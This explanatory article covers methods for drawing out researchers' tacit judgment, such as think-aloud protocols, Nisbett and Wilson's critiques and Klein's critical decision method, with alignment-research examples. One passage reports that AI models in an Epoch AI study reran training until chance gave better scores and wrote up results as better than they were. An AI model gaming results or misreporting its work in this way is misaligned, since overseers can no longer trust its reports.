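# Learning strong researchers' tacit judgment from interviews, think-aloud recordings and research diaries

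## What tacit research judgment is and why people try to extract it

Research judgment, which many researchers call research taste, is the ability to make good open-ended decisions in research, from choosing a problem to deciding which result to pursue. Much of it is tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot fully put it into words. Psychologists have developed ways to recover tacit knowledge from experts, mainly by recording them as they think aloud and interviewing them about past decisions. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, some researchers also publish recordings, working notes and essays about their own work, and newcomers study these to learn how those researchers make decisions.

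Suppose an alignment researcher is training a language model to withstand adversarial prompts, which are inputs meant to make a model misbehave. The researcher changes the training data and retrains the model, and its score rises by one point. A newcomer will probably keep the change and build the next experiment on it. Someone with more experience suspects within seconds that the gain may be due to chance, because training the same model from different random starting values also changes the score. Before believing the gain, they want to know how much scores vary between such runs.

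Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, recruited 24 experts to work on eight AI research problems. In the strongest attempts among the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts measured the spread between repeated runs in their first experiment and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that spread. This rule is easy to state, but applying it takes judgment because every repeat uses up computing time. The researcher has to decide how many repeats a result deserves and when a gain is so large that it needs none.

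Whether this counts as research taste depends on the definition. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who studies the inner workings of neural networks, defined taste narrowly, as roughly the ability to choose good problems to work on. Neel Nanda, who works in the same area, uses the term for all the ambiguous decisions in a project, including which problem to take up, which odd result to follow up, which experiment will give a clear answer, and which finding matters enough to lead the write-up. The researcher who checks for noise is showing a small piece of taste by Nanda's definition, but good technique by Olah's. Nanda's broader definition suits the study of records better, because a recording of one afternoon's work may contain dozens of small decisions and no choice of problem.

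### Why experience teaches it slowly

Olah argues that research taste is hard to develop because finding out whether an idea was any good often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. Someone who tested three ideas a year would finish a five-year doctorate with fifteen results to learn from. Those results are also hard to interpret. A project can fail because of a bad idea, poor execution or bad luck, and the researcher can seldom tell which from the failure alone.

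The argument is stronger for some decisions than for others. A researcher may discover within hours that an experiment was badly designed, and can run many experiments in a month. A choice of research direction may take years to prove right or wrong. So people can learn the tactical parts of judgment by doing, but they have the fewest examples to learn from when choosing problems, the skill that Olah singles out in his definition.

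Records of experts could help with the shortage of feedback. In an evening, a learner can go through decisions that took the expert months to make, and compare each with the choice the learner would have made. Olah's own exercises, such as having a mentor rate a list of ideas, also provide much more feedback of lower quality. The quality is lower because the learner gets the expert's opinion instead of the outcome, and the expert may be wrong. Christian Szegedy, a machine learning researcher whom Olah quotes, recalled that most of the errors in Szegedy's own research came from listening to the criticisms of respected mentors. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are not asked for advice.

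*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often experienced AI safety researchers agree about which of two research proposals is better. Four researchers scored each set of AI-written proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in two separate pairs and revised their scores. Agreement was 53% before the discussion, hardly better than chance, and rose to 68% for revised preferences that the researchers held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with members of the other pair, so the rise cannot come simply from partners giving way to each other. However, the 68% figure mixes the effect of discussion with the effect of dropping less confident answers. Some disagreements were about how well a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal. A learner who copies a single expert's snap verdicts on problems is therefore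 copying a good deal of noise, and would do better to learn the expert's reasons.

### Tacit knowledge

Experts find it hard to give reasons for their judgments. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic explanation in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), starting from ordinary skills. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but may have no idea, or a wrong idea, of how they do it. They attend to the ride as a whole and rely on many small muscular movements, which they notice only through their effect on the ride. In Polanyi's terms, the cyclist has "focal" awareness of the ride and "subsidiary" awareness of the movements. Knowledge is tacit to the extent that a person cannot say what they are relying on.

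Polanyi held that intellectual skills have the same structure. A doctor recognises a disease, and a taxonomist an insect, from features that they could list only in part, and students learn to do it by practising under a teacher. Polanyi extended this to discovery, suggesting that a scientist's hunches may rest largely on clues that the scientist cannot identify. This was a conjecture by analogy with perception, and Polanyi offered no experiment on scientists to support it, but it does fit what choosing a problem requires. Polanyi (1957), in *Problem Solving*, wrote that an investigator has to sense that something is hidden but within reach, weigh their own ability against the likely difficulty, and guess whether the answer will be worth the talent, labour and money. Experienced people make such estimates fairly reliably, even though nobody has the facts for them in advance. Polanyi regarded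 recognising a problem that is both solvable and worth solving as a discovery in its own right.

Polanyi's account leaves room for extraction, since he accepted that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill and that the results help in training. But a learner who has mastered the separate movements still has to find out how to combine them, and any instruction leaves a gap that learners must close by their own effort. Attention to the parts can also spoil the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball. If that holds for research, asking experts to explain themselves while they work could change what the observer is trying to record.

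Polanyi's preferred remedy was apprenticeship. In a passage reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, he argued that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master picks up even rules that the master does not know. But the apprentice must imitate to some degree uncritically, and so cannot tell the master's useful habits from the useless ones.

The sociologist Harry Collins thought Polanyi's term covered three kinds of tacit knowledge, which *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) separates by what keeps people from stating them. Each kind calls for a different approach to extracting it.

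Relational tacit knowledge is what people could say but have not said. Sometimes they are keeping a secret, but more often the expert does not realise what the other person needs to know, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences" in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Collins's first study, published in 1974, followed scientists learning to build a new type of laser. Much of what they could learn only through contact with people who had already built one turned out to be relational tacit knowledge. The habit of measuring noise first is probably another example, since an expert may think it too obvious to mention. Good questions can bring out such knowledge a piece at a time, so interviews should work best for this kind, especially if the interviewer knows where newcomers go wrong.

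Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that people have but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle, so asking them about it is little use. Collins holds that science can in principle explain such skills, so the natural way to study them is to observe and measure them. Alignment researchers work mostly at a computer, so this kind of knowledge probably matters less to them than to surgeons or laser builders.

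Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living or working in that community. Collins's examples include the rules of a language and the understanding that lets a cyclist ride in traffic. In a bakery, machines can take over much of the master baker's work, but not the judgment of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Researchers make closely similar judgments about what counts as a convincing result or an interesting question. Collins does not expect anyone to make this knowledge explicit by building incrementally on current understanding. If he is right, a record can show a learner many examples of a community's standards, but the learner will need to take part in the work to apply those standards to a new case. The standards can also be mistaken, and Olah advises researchers to ask how their own community's taste has been wrong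 in recent years.

The three kinds usually occur together, and Collins notes that they feel alike to the person who lacks them. An interviewer who fails to get an answer therefore cannot easily tell whether the expert is unable to put the knowledge into words or the question was poor. This is a practical reason to keep asking and to use more than one method.

### Reports and behaviour

Evidence about an expert's judgment comes from what they report during the task, what they report afterwards, and what they do. A live report, or think-aloud protocol, is a recording of someone saying what they are thinking as they work. In the example of the one-point gain, it might record the researcher muttering that the result looks like noise. A retrospective report is given after the task. In an interview a month later, the same researcher can explain why they distrusted the score, but may give a plausible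 reason instead of the real one. Psychologists who study verbal reports examine when each kind can be believed.

Inference from behaviour does not require the expert's account, so it can reveal knowledge that the expert would report wrongly. Jaffe and Sherburn used it when they read transcripts and noticed who measured the noise first. Polanyi described experiments in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon expected a shock when one of those syllables appeared. When asked which syllables they were, however, the subjects named the wrong ones, so an interviewer relying only on their answers would have recorded a false rule.

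Behaviour has the opposite weakness, because it shows what a researcher chose but not why. A researcher who repeats every experiment five times may have estimated the noise, or may be following a habit from their old laboratory. Researchers with these different reasons would act differently on a problem where repeats are useless or far too expensive, and a learner who knows only the behaviour cannot tell which of them to imitate.

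### How AI systems do at research judgment

AI developers also want records of human judgment. Much safety research has no automatic test of success, so, as Baig and colleagues argue, developers have to use human judgment in place of a right answer when they evaluate models on it. Models already do well at some parts of research judgment. In TasteVal, the model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate, fixed AI agent writes and runs the code. Jaffe and Sherburn score the model by how much computing time it saves compared with the best human expert. If the expert needs 40 hours on a graphics processor to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

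Owen and Bye (2026) found in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that models did much worse on a harder task. Their organisation, Epoch AI, gave two models 3,000 processor-hours each to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had not seen. After an adjustment for slower training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which is the opposite of what the strongest human experts did in TasteVal. The models' write-ups also made the results look better than they were.

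The two findings are compatible. TasteVal supplies the problem and a quick, reliable score, so it does not test the choice of problems. It also rewards skilful use of known methods. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. Epoch AI asked for novelty, which TasteVal does not require, but its only yardstick was a single published method, and both models it tested are older than Opus 5.5.

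Models have also done less well at judging in advance which research is worth doing. The final TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, which Baig and colleagues selected for clear differences in score. Fable 5 agreed with the human preferences 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose and rank 415 small experiments, then had a separate agent attempt them all. AI auditors judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourite more often than random picks would, but Kanke could not show that they were better than the first experiment each model wrote down.

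## Thinking aloud: what it captures and what it changes

A think-aloud recording can mislead a learner because the researcher may leave important thoughts unspoken, and because speaking may change how the researcher works. *Verbal Reports as Data*, by the psychologists Ericsson and Simon (1980), gives the standard account of when each happens.

### What reaches speech

Ericsson and Simon's model starts from short-term memory, which holds whatever a person is currently attending to, perhaps four familiar items. People can report what is in it now, but they can recall earlier contents only if those reached long-term memory before newer thoughts pushed them out. Ericsson and Simon estimate that storing one new item takes eight to ten seconds. Many thoughts pass faster than that, so a live report should preserve a good deal that an interview an hour later would miss.

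In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) give the example of someone multiplying 24 by 36 aloud. The speaker mentions intermediate results, such as "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four" and "seven twenty". They do not say how they knew that six fours are twenty-four, because that answer comes from long-term memory in one step, with nothing in between to notice.

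Recognition leaves just as little to report. A person may recognise a familiar pattern in 50 to 100 milliseconds, and only the result enters short-term memory. As people practise a slower process, its middle steps also stop passing through short-term memory, and it becomes roughly ten times faster and much harder to report. A beginner can therefore describe steps that an expert no longer notices. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment by Rees and Israel (1935), who gave people a long series of anagrams with the letters scrambled in the same simple order. People came to favour solutions that fitted this order without reporting that there was one. When the order was more complicated, they did notice it.

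An experienced researcher who glances at a training curve and says "that's a bug" is probably recognising something in this way. The recording will contain the verdict but not the features of the curve that prompted it. If the recording also shows the screen, a learner can see the curve and guess which features mattered.

Ericsson and Simon report that when experts think aloud, they voice the planning, evaluation and reasoning that contribute to their better performance. Chess grandmasters talk through the moves they are weighing, but tend to leave out whatever brought a move to mind. If researchers are similar, a recording should reveal a lot about deliberate choices, such as which of two experiments to run first, but little about where the idea for either experiment came from. If a researcher doesn't mention a consideration, that is also only weak evidence that it played no part. The psychologist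 Karl Duncker, whom Ericsson and Simon quote, thought a protocol "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

### Three levels of verbalization

Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of verbalization by how much a person has to do to a thought before saying it.

At Level 1, the thought is already in words or numbers, and the person says it aloud. For example, a researcher comparing two accuracy scores might mutter "seventy-one, seventy-two". Ericsson and Simon predicted that speaking such thoughts would change neither the thinking nor its speed.

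At Level 2, the person has to put a picture or some other non-verbal impression into words. For example, a researcher looking at a graph might say "it drops, then goes flat about here". Finding the words takes time, so the work may slow down and some thoughts may go unspoken, but the course of the thinking should stay largely the same.

Level 3 requires extra thinking. The researcher might have to report only one type of thought, such as every warning sign they notice in a log, or explain a decision: "I'm rerunning this because the gain is smaller than the noise." They may not have had that reason in mind when they decided. If so, they have to work it out afterwards, and may then act on it in their next decision.

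Experiments with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle show how large this effect can be. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Gagné and Smith (1962) made some people state a reason for every move while they practised on puzzles with two to five discs. They found shorter solutions than the others, and later did much better on a puzzle with six discs. In Wilder and Harvey (1971), people told to give their reasons silently also made fewer moves. The improvement therefore seems to come from looking for reasons, whether or not people say them aloud.

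A researcher who explains every step to an audience may likewise be working more carefully than usual. Ericsson and Simon argue that explaining also pushes people towards orderly strategies that are easy to communicate. These changes may make the recording more useful for teaching, but they also make it a less accurate record of how the researcher normally decides.

*Think-Aloud Computing* (Krosnick, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) studied speech during computer work that is closer to research. Twelve people wrote code, built 3D models or made slides. They talked while doing one 15-minute task and after finishing another, imagining each time that they or a colleague would later need to understand the work. The median participant made 61 utterances during the task and 16 afterwards. Participants mentioned more small steps, frustrations, plans and decisions during the task, and more limitations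 and unfinished work afterwards. One programmer, who had no complete plan, found it hard to justify each action while doing it, because the request to inform a colleague had pushed them into Level 3.

### Running a session

A psychologist who wants Level 1 and Level 2 speech proceeds roughly as follows.

1. Choose a task that calls on the skill and can be done alone. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess players positions from games they did not know and asked for the best move, so there was no opponent to overhear them. An alignment researcher could get an unfamiliar set of results and decide what to run next.
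2. Tell the participant to concentrate on the task and say whatever comes to mind, without describing or explaining it to anyone.
3. Give a few warm-up tasks, such as the multiplication above. Ericsson and Simon recommend this because many people, students especially, expect to have to explain themselves.
4. Stay quiet during the task. If the participant falls silent for long, say something neutral such as "keep talking". "Why did you do that?" would move them to Level 3.
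5. Transcribe the recording with its fragments and slips. People who are really thinking aloud mostly speak in incomplete phrases and rarely correct themselves, so a run of polished sentences suggests that the speaker has started addressing a listener.
6. Divide the transcript into segments. Krosnick and colleagues ended an utterance at any pause longer than a second, then analysed stretches of speech that shared a meaning.
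7. Code the segments, which means assigning each to a category. The psychologist first works out the different ways in which someone could do the task, to know what to look for. Categories for a research session might include stating a hypothesis, predicting a result and doubting a measurement.
8. Have a second person code the same segments independently, and compare.

The comparison in the last step needs a correction for chance agreement. Suppose two coders agree on 80% of segments, but would agree on 50% if they assigned their labels at random in the same proportions. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A low value usually means the categories are vague or the coders are reading their own ideas into the transcript. High agreement does not make the categories useful, since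 coders can agree perfectly on something trivial.

### Whether people know their own reasons

Learners mostly want to know why an expert made a choice, but a session run in this way avoids asking. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gave grounds for distrusting the answer, arguing that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked for a reason, people apply a theory about what would plausibly cause such a choice, and this may feel to them like looking inward.

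Nisbett and Wilson ran one experiment in a shop, presenting it as a consumer survey. They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson accept that some may have denied it to avoid looking foolish.

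In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job application in which the experimenters had varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee at the interview. The readers judged the applicant and then rated how much each detail had affected their judgments. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed what effect such details would have. For judgments of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. For how much the readers liked the applicant, their reports had a correlation of −0.31 with the true effects. The readers and the outsiders gave similar answers on every judgment, which suggests that both were drawing on the same common-sense theories. However, each correlation covers only five details, and critics have disputed the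 statistical tests.

This comparison suggests checking an expert's explanation against the guess of a colleague who has not seen the work. If the colleague would guess the same reason, the explanation is not evidence that the expert observed their own thinking.

Ericsson and Simon replied that these experiments had asked for things that were never in short-term memory. Shoppers do not consider what they would have chosen had the stockings been in another order, so they have no such thought to remember. Participants could also answer many of the questions without consulting memory. Ericsson and Simon also objected that most of the questions came too late, but this point is weaker, since Nisbett and Wilson say that they often asked within seconds. Nisbett and Wilson do accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do and what intermediate results they have reached, which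 is what Ericsson and Simon wanted to record.

Both sides also discuss a problem-solving experiment by Norman Maier (1931). People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for them to hold both at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds, by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum until they could catch it. Fewer than a third mentioned Maier's hint, even after persistent questioning. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in several steps did report the hint. Those who didn't report it said the idea had come all at once, so the hint may have passed through short-term memory too briefly to be remembered. But Maier had also shown some people a useless hint before the real one, and all of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one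 had helped. Forgetting alone does not explain why they named the wrong cause.

Ericsson and Simon's reply works for reports of what someone was thinking about, but Nisbett and Wilson's doubts about reported causes remain. Ericsson and Simon said that nobody had yet run experiments designed to test their explanation of the conflicting results. If a researcher says during a task "I wonder if this is just the random seed", a learner can be fairly confident that the thought occurred. If the researcher later says "I chose this experiment because it was the most informative", the learner should treat that as a hypothesis and check it against the researcher's other choices. Choosing the most informative experiment may still be good advice, even if that isn't why the researcher chose this one.

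### Tests of whether speaking changes performance

The best evidence that thinking aloud is harmless comes from well-defined tasks. In a study that Ericsson and Simon review, Karpf (1973) had 40 people think aloud and 20 work silently while they learned which feature distinguished the correct letter in each pair. The groups solved about as many problems, but the people thinking aloud took around 50% longer. Newell and Simon compared seven people who thought aloud while working on two logic proofs with 64 who had worked on the same proofs silently. Both groups explored essentially the same steps, including the same dead ends, and succeeded about equally often. Karpf's task resembles looking for a pattern in a model's outputs, and the logic task resembles working through a derivation.

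The results for planning are less clear. When Ericsson gave people sliding puzzles with numbered tiles, those who thought aloud made more moves on the first several problems, perhaps because the silent group planned further ahead. But the silent group typed their moves into a computer instead of telling an experimenter, and this may have caused the difference.

In the revised edition of their book *Protocol analysis* (1993), Ericsson and Simon added around 30 newer studies that they considered consistent with the model. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) then combined the results of 94 studies in a meta-analysis. According to *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the meta-analysis found no evidence that prompting people to think aloud changes their behaviour. This supports recording the parts of research that resemble the tasks in those studies, such as analysing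 data or debugging. It does not cover a researcher choosing a direction over several months, since no think-aloud session lasts that long.

Asking for explanations is riskier, even with experts. Baranowski had psychologists make two series of clinical judgments. During the second series, some had to talk, and the experimenter asked questions whenever a case seemed to need more explanation. They took two to three times as long as when working silently, and their first judgments predicted their second less well, which suggests they had begun to weigh the evidence differently. A senior researcher who has to justify every score while rating project proposals might also rate them differently.

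The main evidence of harm concerns insight problems, which people tend to solve by suddenly seeing the problem in a new way. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993, *Thoughts Beyond Words*) interrupted people partway through such problems and had some describe their strategy so far while others did something unrelated. Those who described their strategy were significantly less successful. A second experiment repeated the result and ruled out that the others had just benefited from a break. Schooler and Melcher (1995, *The ineffability of insight*) found that verbalizing harmed performance on insight problems but not on analytic ones. One explanation for such effects, from Lane and Schooler (2004, *Skimming the surface*), is that describing something draws attention to the parts that are easy to put into words and away from the rest.

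Ericsson (2002) objected that experiments of this type prescribe what people verbalize, whereas his procedure lets people express their thoughts freely. His objection is fair for the interruptions, because stopping to describe a strategy is Level 3. But Lane and Schooler say that ordinary thinking aloud also disrupted insight in the 1993 experiments. Later results are mixed. Some experiments showed no harm, while in others people who thought aloud fell behind at first but had caught up by the end.

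The closest activity in research is probably rethinking a question that has resisted every approach so far. It would be sensible not to interrupt a researcher at that point to ask for their strategy. Recording ordinary thinking aloud may still be worthwhile, but if the researcher doesn't find the new idea while being recorded, that would be weak evidence about how well they work alone.

### Coding thousands of transcripts automatically

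For a long time, think-aloud studies stayed small because coding the recordings took so much work, and the classic ones had only one or a few participants. Wurgaft and colleagues automated most of the coding. They recruited 700 people online to play the Game of 24, in which the player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides four numbers to make 24. With 4, 6, 1 and 1, for example, 4 × 6 × 1 × 1 works. They asked 640 of the participants to think aloud and kept the other 60 as a comparison group. Each person did two practice problems and then ten real ones, with three minutes for each. Software checked the sound level every 20 seconds and prompted quiet participants to speak more.

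OpenAI's Whisper, a speech recognition model, transcribed the recordings. A language model then turned each transcript into a graph whose points are the sets of numbers available to the player and whose lines are the operations the player considered. Another program checked each graph for mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic, and sent faulty ones back for correction up to five times. Wurgaft and colleagues removed unusable recordings, most of which contained no relevant speech, and were left with 4,947 attempts by 541 people.

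To measure accuracy, two of them coded 50 attempts by hand and counted the changes needed to turn one coder's graph into another's. All seven language models they tried agreed with the humans less well than the humans agreed with each other. But the graphs from the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were often about as close to a human's as another human's would be, and they usually captured the path to the solution. Newer models would probably do better. Hand coding the 50 attempts took 8 hours and 15 minutes. At that rate, the full set would take 816 hours. Claude coded it in under two hours for $74, or about one and a half cents per attempt.

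The large sample also allowed a good test of whether speaking changed the task. On the same problems, people who thought aloud were right 49% of the time and people who worked silently 53%, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those who thought aloud took 125 seconds on average, compared with 118 for those who worked silently. The same problems were hard for both groups, so thinking aloud probably slowed people down without changing how they reasoned.

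The transcripts also contained information that the scores did not. People solved 20% of the problems that required division, compared with 59% of the others. Of those who failed the division problems, 47% had never tried dividing. They needed to be reminded of division more than they needed practice at it. A mentor could similarly use recordings of novice researchers to distinguish those who never think of checking for noise from those who check for it badly.

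At these prices, a research group could afford to code every session it records, but deciding on the categories is difficult. The Game of 24 has only four operations, and a program can check each step, whereas nobody can list all the possible moves in a research project. Even for the game, Wurgaft and colleagues had no place in their graphs for a remark like "There has to be some multiplication here". That remark expresses a hunch about the solution, and such hunches are much of what a learner would want to find in a recording of a researcher.

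## Structured interviews about past decisions

Many of the decisions that learners want to understand were made in the past, so psychologists have to study them by interviewing people afterwards. In these interviews, people may explain a choice with a theory that is merely plausible, a risk that Nisbett and Wilson described. Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a family of interview and observation methods for finding the cues, decisions and knowledge behind skilled work. A cue is a feature of the situation that the expert notices and acts on.

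CTA has three stages. The analyst first elicits knowledge, often by getting experts to describe real cases in detail. They then analyze the transcripts by dividing them into segments, coding the segments and comparing cases to find patterns. Finally, they represent the findings in a form other people can use, such as a list of cues, a table of decisions or a training exercise.

The best form for presenting interview findings depends on the reader. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, report that many administrators much preferred short case stories to tables. One sponsor was considering an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from experts, for work that data analysts did. The stories gave the sponsor a better idea of what the analysts' skill involved, and the project ended.

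### The critical decision method

The critical decision method is a cognitive task analysis (CTA) interview in which the interviewer takes someone through one past incident several times, asking set questions at each decision. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed it in the 1980s while studying fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute, according to the *Critical Decision Method* page on Klein's website. Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor published the standard description in 1989.

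The questions reflect what Klein's group learned about fire commanders, who often did not compare options side by side. A commander would recognise a fire as a familiar type and so know what goal to pursue, which cues to watch, what to expect next and what the usual response was. If there was time, the commander imagined carrying out that response, and considered another only if the first seemed likely to fail. One rescuer, who had to lift an unconscious woman from an overpass, thought of a harness, saw that it would not work, rejected a second piece of standard equipment and then settled on a ladder belt, without comparing any two of them. Asking only about the pros and cons of each option would miss most of this, so interviewers also ask about cues, goals and expectations.

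The following example is invented. An alignment researcher trains a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to detect when the model is lying. The probe is right on 97% of the prompts kept back for testing. That afternoon the researcher drops the project, telling a colleague that the result "felt too clean". Three weeks later, an interviewer tries to find out what this meant. (Klein and MacGregor call their set questions "probes" too, but the two uses of the word are unrelated.)

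The interviewer first chooses an incident. Klein and MacGregor look for recent incidents, usually from the previous three months, in which someone with less experience might have failed. They also look for mistakes. The lie detector incident is a good choice because many newcomers would have written up the 97% result as a success.

The researcher then tells the whole story while the interviewer mostly listens. Klein and MacGregor found that people cooperated more when the interviewer began by listening and left detailed questions until later. In this case the story takes two minutes. The detector's score was too good, so the researcher moved on to something else.

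Next, they go through the events again and build a timeline of what happened and what the researcher knew at each point. This clears up inconsistencies and can bring back forgotten details. The day before, the researcher had written 2,000 prompts, half of which gave the model a reason to lie. The researcher skimmed the file in the morning, saw the score at half past two and dropped the project at four.

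On the timeline, the interviewer marks the decision points, where someone could have acted differently even if the researcher never considered doing so. There are two here: whether to believe the score, and whether to repair the experiment. At each one, the interviewer asks about several things:

- Cues. One fire commander used the colour of the smoke to judge how hot a fire was.
- Goals, and whether they changed. A commander might give up on putting out a fire and start evacuating the building.
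- Expectations, meaning what the person thought would happen next.
- Similar past cases. One commander moved a crowd back after remembering a billboard that had crashed into the street when its supports burned away.
- Options that the person considered or rejected, and why.
- Information that the person wanted but did not have.

When the interviewer asks what the researcher had noticed by half past two, the researcher mentions only the score. Earlier detectors had scored about 80%, so the researcher had expected something similar. The interviewer then points to the morning on the timeline and asks what they saw in the file. The researcher now remembers that most of the lying prompts ran onto a second line on the screen, while the honest ones fitted on one. A model's activations contain information about text length, so the detector might have been measuring length instead of lying.

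The researcher had considered rewriting the honest prompts to the same length and testing again. That would have taken two days, and they expected the score to fall to about 60%. The interviewer asks what information would have helped. The researcher says they would have liked to know how well length alone predicted lying, then realises they could have found out in ten minutes.

The interviewer finishes with "what if" questions. Klein and MacGregor found these useful with wildfire commanders, who revealed their expectations and reasons by describing what would have happened if they had not acted. The researcher says they would have kept the detector and tried it on a different kind of lie if the prompts had been equally long. They would probably have believed the score if it had been 80%. This second answer reveals a weakness, because prompt length could have produced that score too, and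 the researcher would have missed the flaw because they look for one only when a result is surprising.

The interviewer also asks what a beginner would have done. The researcher thinks a beginner would have written more prompts the same way, scored 97% again and felt reassured.

After the interview, the analyst summarises the two decisions in a table.

| | Believe the score? | Repair the experiment? |
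|---|---|---|
| Goal | A detector that works on lies in general | Good use of the next few days |
| Cue | The lying prompts were longer | Matching the lengths would take two days |
| Expectation | A score of about 80% | A score of about 60% after the repair |
| Option rejected | Accept the 97% | Match the lengths and test again |
| Information wanted | How well length alone predicts lying | The same |
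| Choice | Suspect the prompts | Drop the detector |
| What would have changed it | Prompts of equal length, or a less surprising score | A quicker check |
| Likely beginner's mistake | Testing on more prompts of the same kind | Improving the detector before fixing the prompts |

### Why one incident yields more than general advice

In the interview, the researcher gave an expected score and a specific flaw to check for. If the interviewer had instead asked how to tell whether a result is trustworthy, the researcher might have said "be suspicious of anything that looks too good", which is sound advice but doesn't tell a newcomer how good is too good or where to look for the flaw.

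Asking about one incident also prompts the expert to recall what happened, whereas they could answer a request for general principles entirely from theory. The interviewer can then verify facts in the account. In this case, the prompt file would show whether the lying prompts were longer.

Klein and MacGregor add that experts are often most valuable on rare problems that textbooks do not cover. They compare expertise to fluency in a language, which nobody can explain by listing its sounds, grammar and vocabulary. General advice tends to describe the routine part of the work, where a reasonably trained person already does well.

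One incident can still mislead because it may be unusual. The researcher's suspicion of long prompts, for example, might come from a single bad experience. An analyst therefore needs several incidents from each expert, preferably including some in which the expert was wrong.

### Memory, hindsight and the interviewer

Klein and MacGregor say that people remember critical incidents well even after a year or more. These are vivid events, sometimes with lives at stake, that people have often thought about and discussed since. Most research decisions are duller, and a researcher may soon forget a result they dropped in an afternoon. Frequent discussion can also turn a confused event into a tidy story. Interviewers should probably ask about research decisions within days, with the experiment logs and messages at hand.

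Klein and MacGregor found it particularly difficult to get the critical cues behind fast decisions, where an expert had simply recognised a situation. It was easier when the expert had had time to deliberate, as Ericsson and Simon's model would predict. The method is therefore weakest for some of the most tacit knowledge. In the invented example, the cue came out only because the researcher remembered seeing the long prompts hours before the score.

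Hindsight can change an account even when the expert remembers the events. Suppose someone publishes a paper next month showing that many lie detectors rely on prompt length. The researcher may then remember being sure about the length, when at the time they had only a vague doubt. They may also come to believe they had thought of the ten-minute check. The timeline helps somewhat, because the interviewer can keep asking what the researcher knew at half past two, but a message sent that afternoon would be better evidence.

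The interviewer can also suggest answers to the expert. Asking "Were the lying prompts longer?" encourages the expert to say yes, and the expert may then believe that length was the reason. Asking "What had you seen by then?" is safer. Even neutral questions imply that there must have been a good reason, though some decisions may have had none.

Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, writes that people used to need a long apprenticeship to learn to interview experts with the critical decision method. In 1998, Militello and Robert Hutton published a simpler set of methods for people without a background in cognitive psychology. The interviewer first draws a diagram of the task with the expert, then uses a list of questions to collect examples of expertise, and finally explores one simulated incident in depth.

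The simulated incident would suit research groups particularly well. An interviewer could show the same suspicious result to five senior researchers and ask each what they noticed and what they would do next. If four of them asked about prompt length, that would be much better evidence of a shared skill than one researcher's story. Nobody would know the outcome, so hindsight could not affect the answers. But the researchers would have no stake in the project, so they might be more willing to drop a simulated result than one of their own.

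### Neonatal nurses

In a study published in 1993, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the critical decision method to interview nurses in neonatal intensive care. They wanted to turn the nurses' intuition about sick babies into concrete signs that others could look for. The nurses described cues to infection beyond those in the training texts. In their grant abstract, listed on Grantome, the researchers proposed to summarise the interviews in a profile of nurses' decisions and have both experienced and novice nurses judge how valid and useful the profile was.

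Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, applied the same method to necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease in which part of a baby's bowel becomes infected and dies. Early detection is critical to survival, but each early sign is also common in premature babies without the disease. Militello interviewed 19 nurses from three hospitals. Fourteen were highly experienced nurses whom their managers had nominated as experts in assessing patients, and five had less experience. Each interview lasted one and a half to two hours.

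Each nurse first described a case in which they had correctly suspected the disease. The interviewers then asked for a false alarm, and for a case that the nurse had missed or mistaken for something else. Asking about errors is useful because if nurses described only their successes, every cue they mentioned would seem to predict the disease, including cues that also appear in healthy babies.

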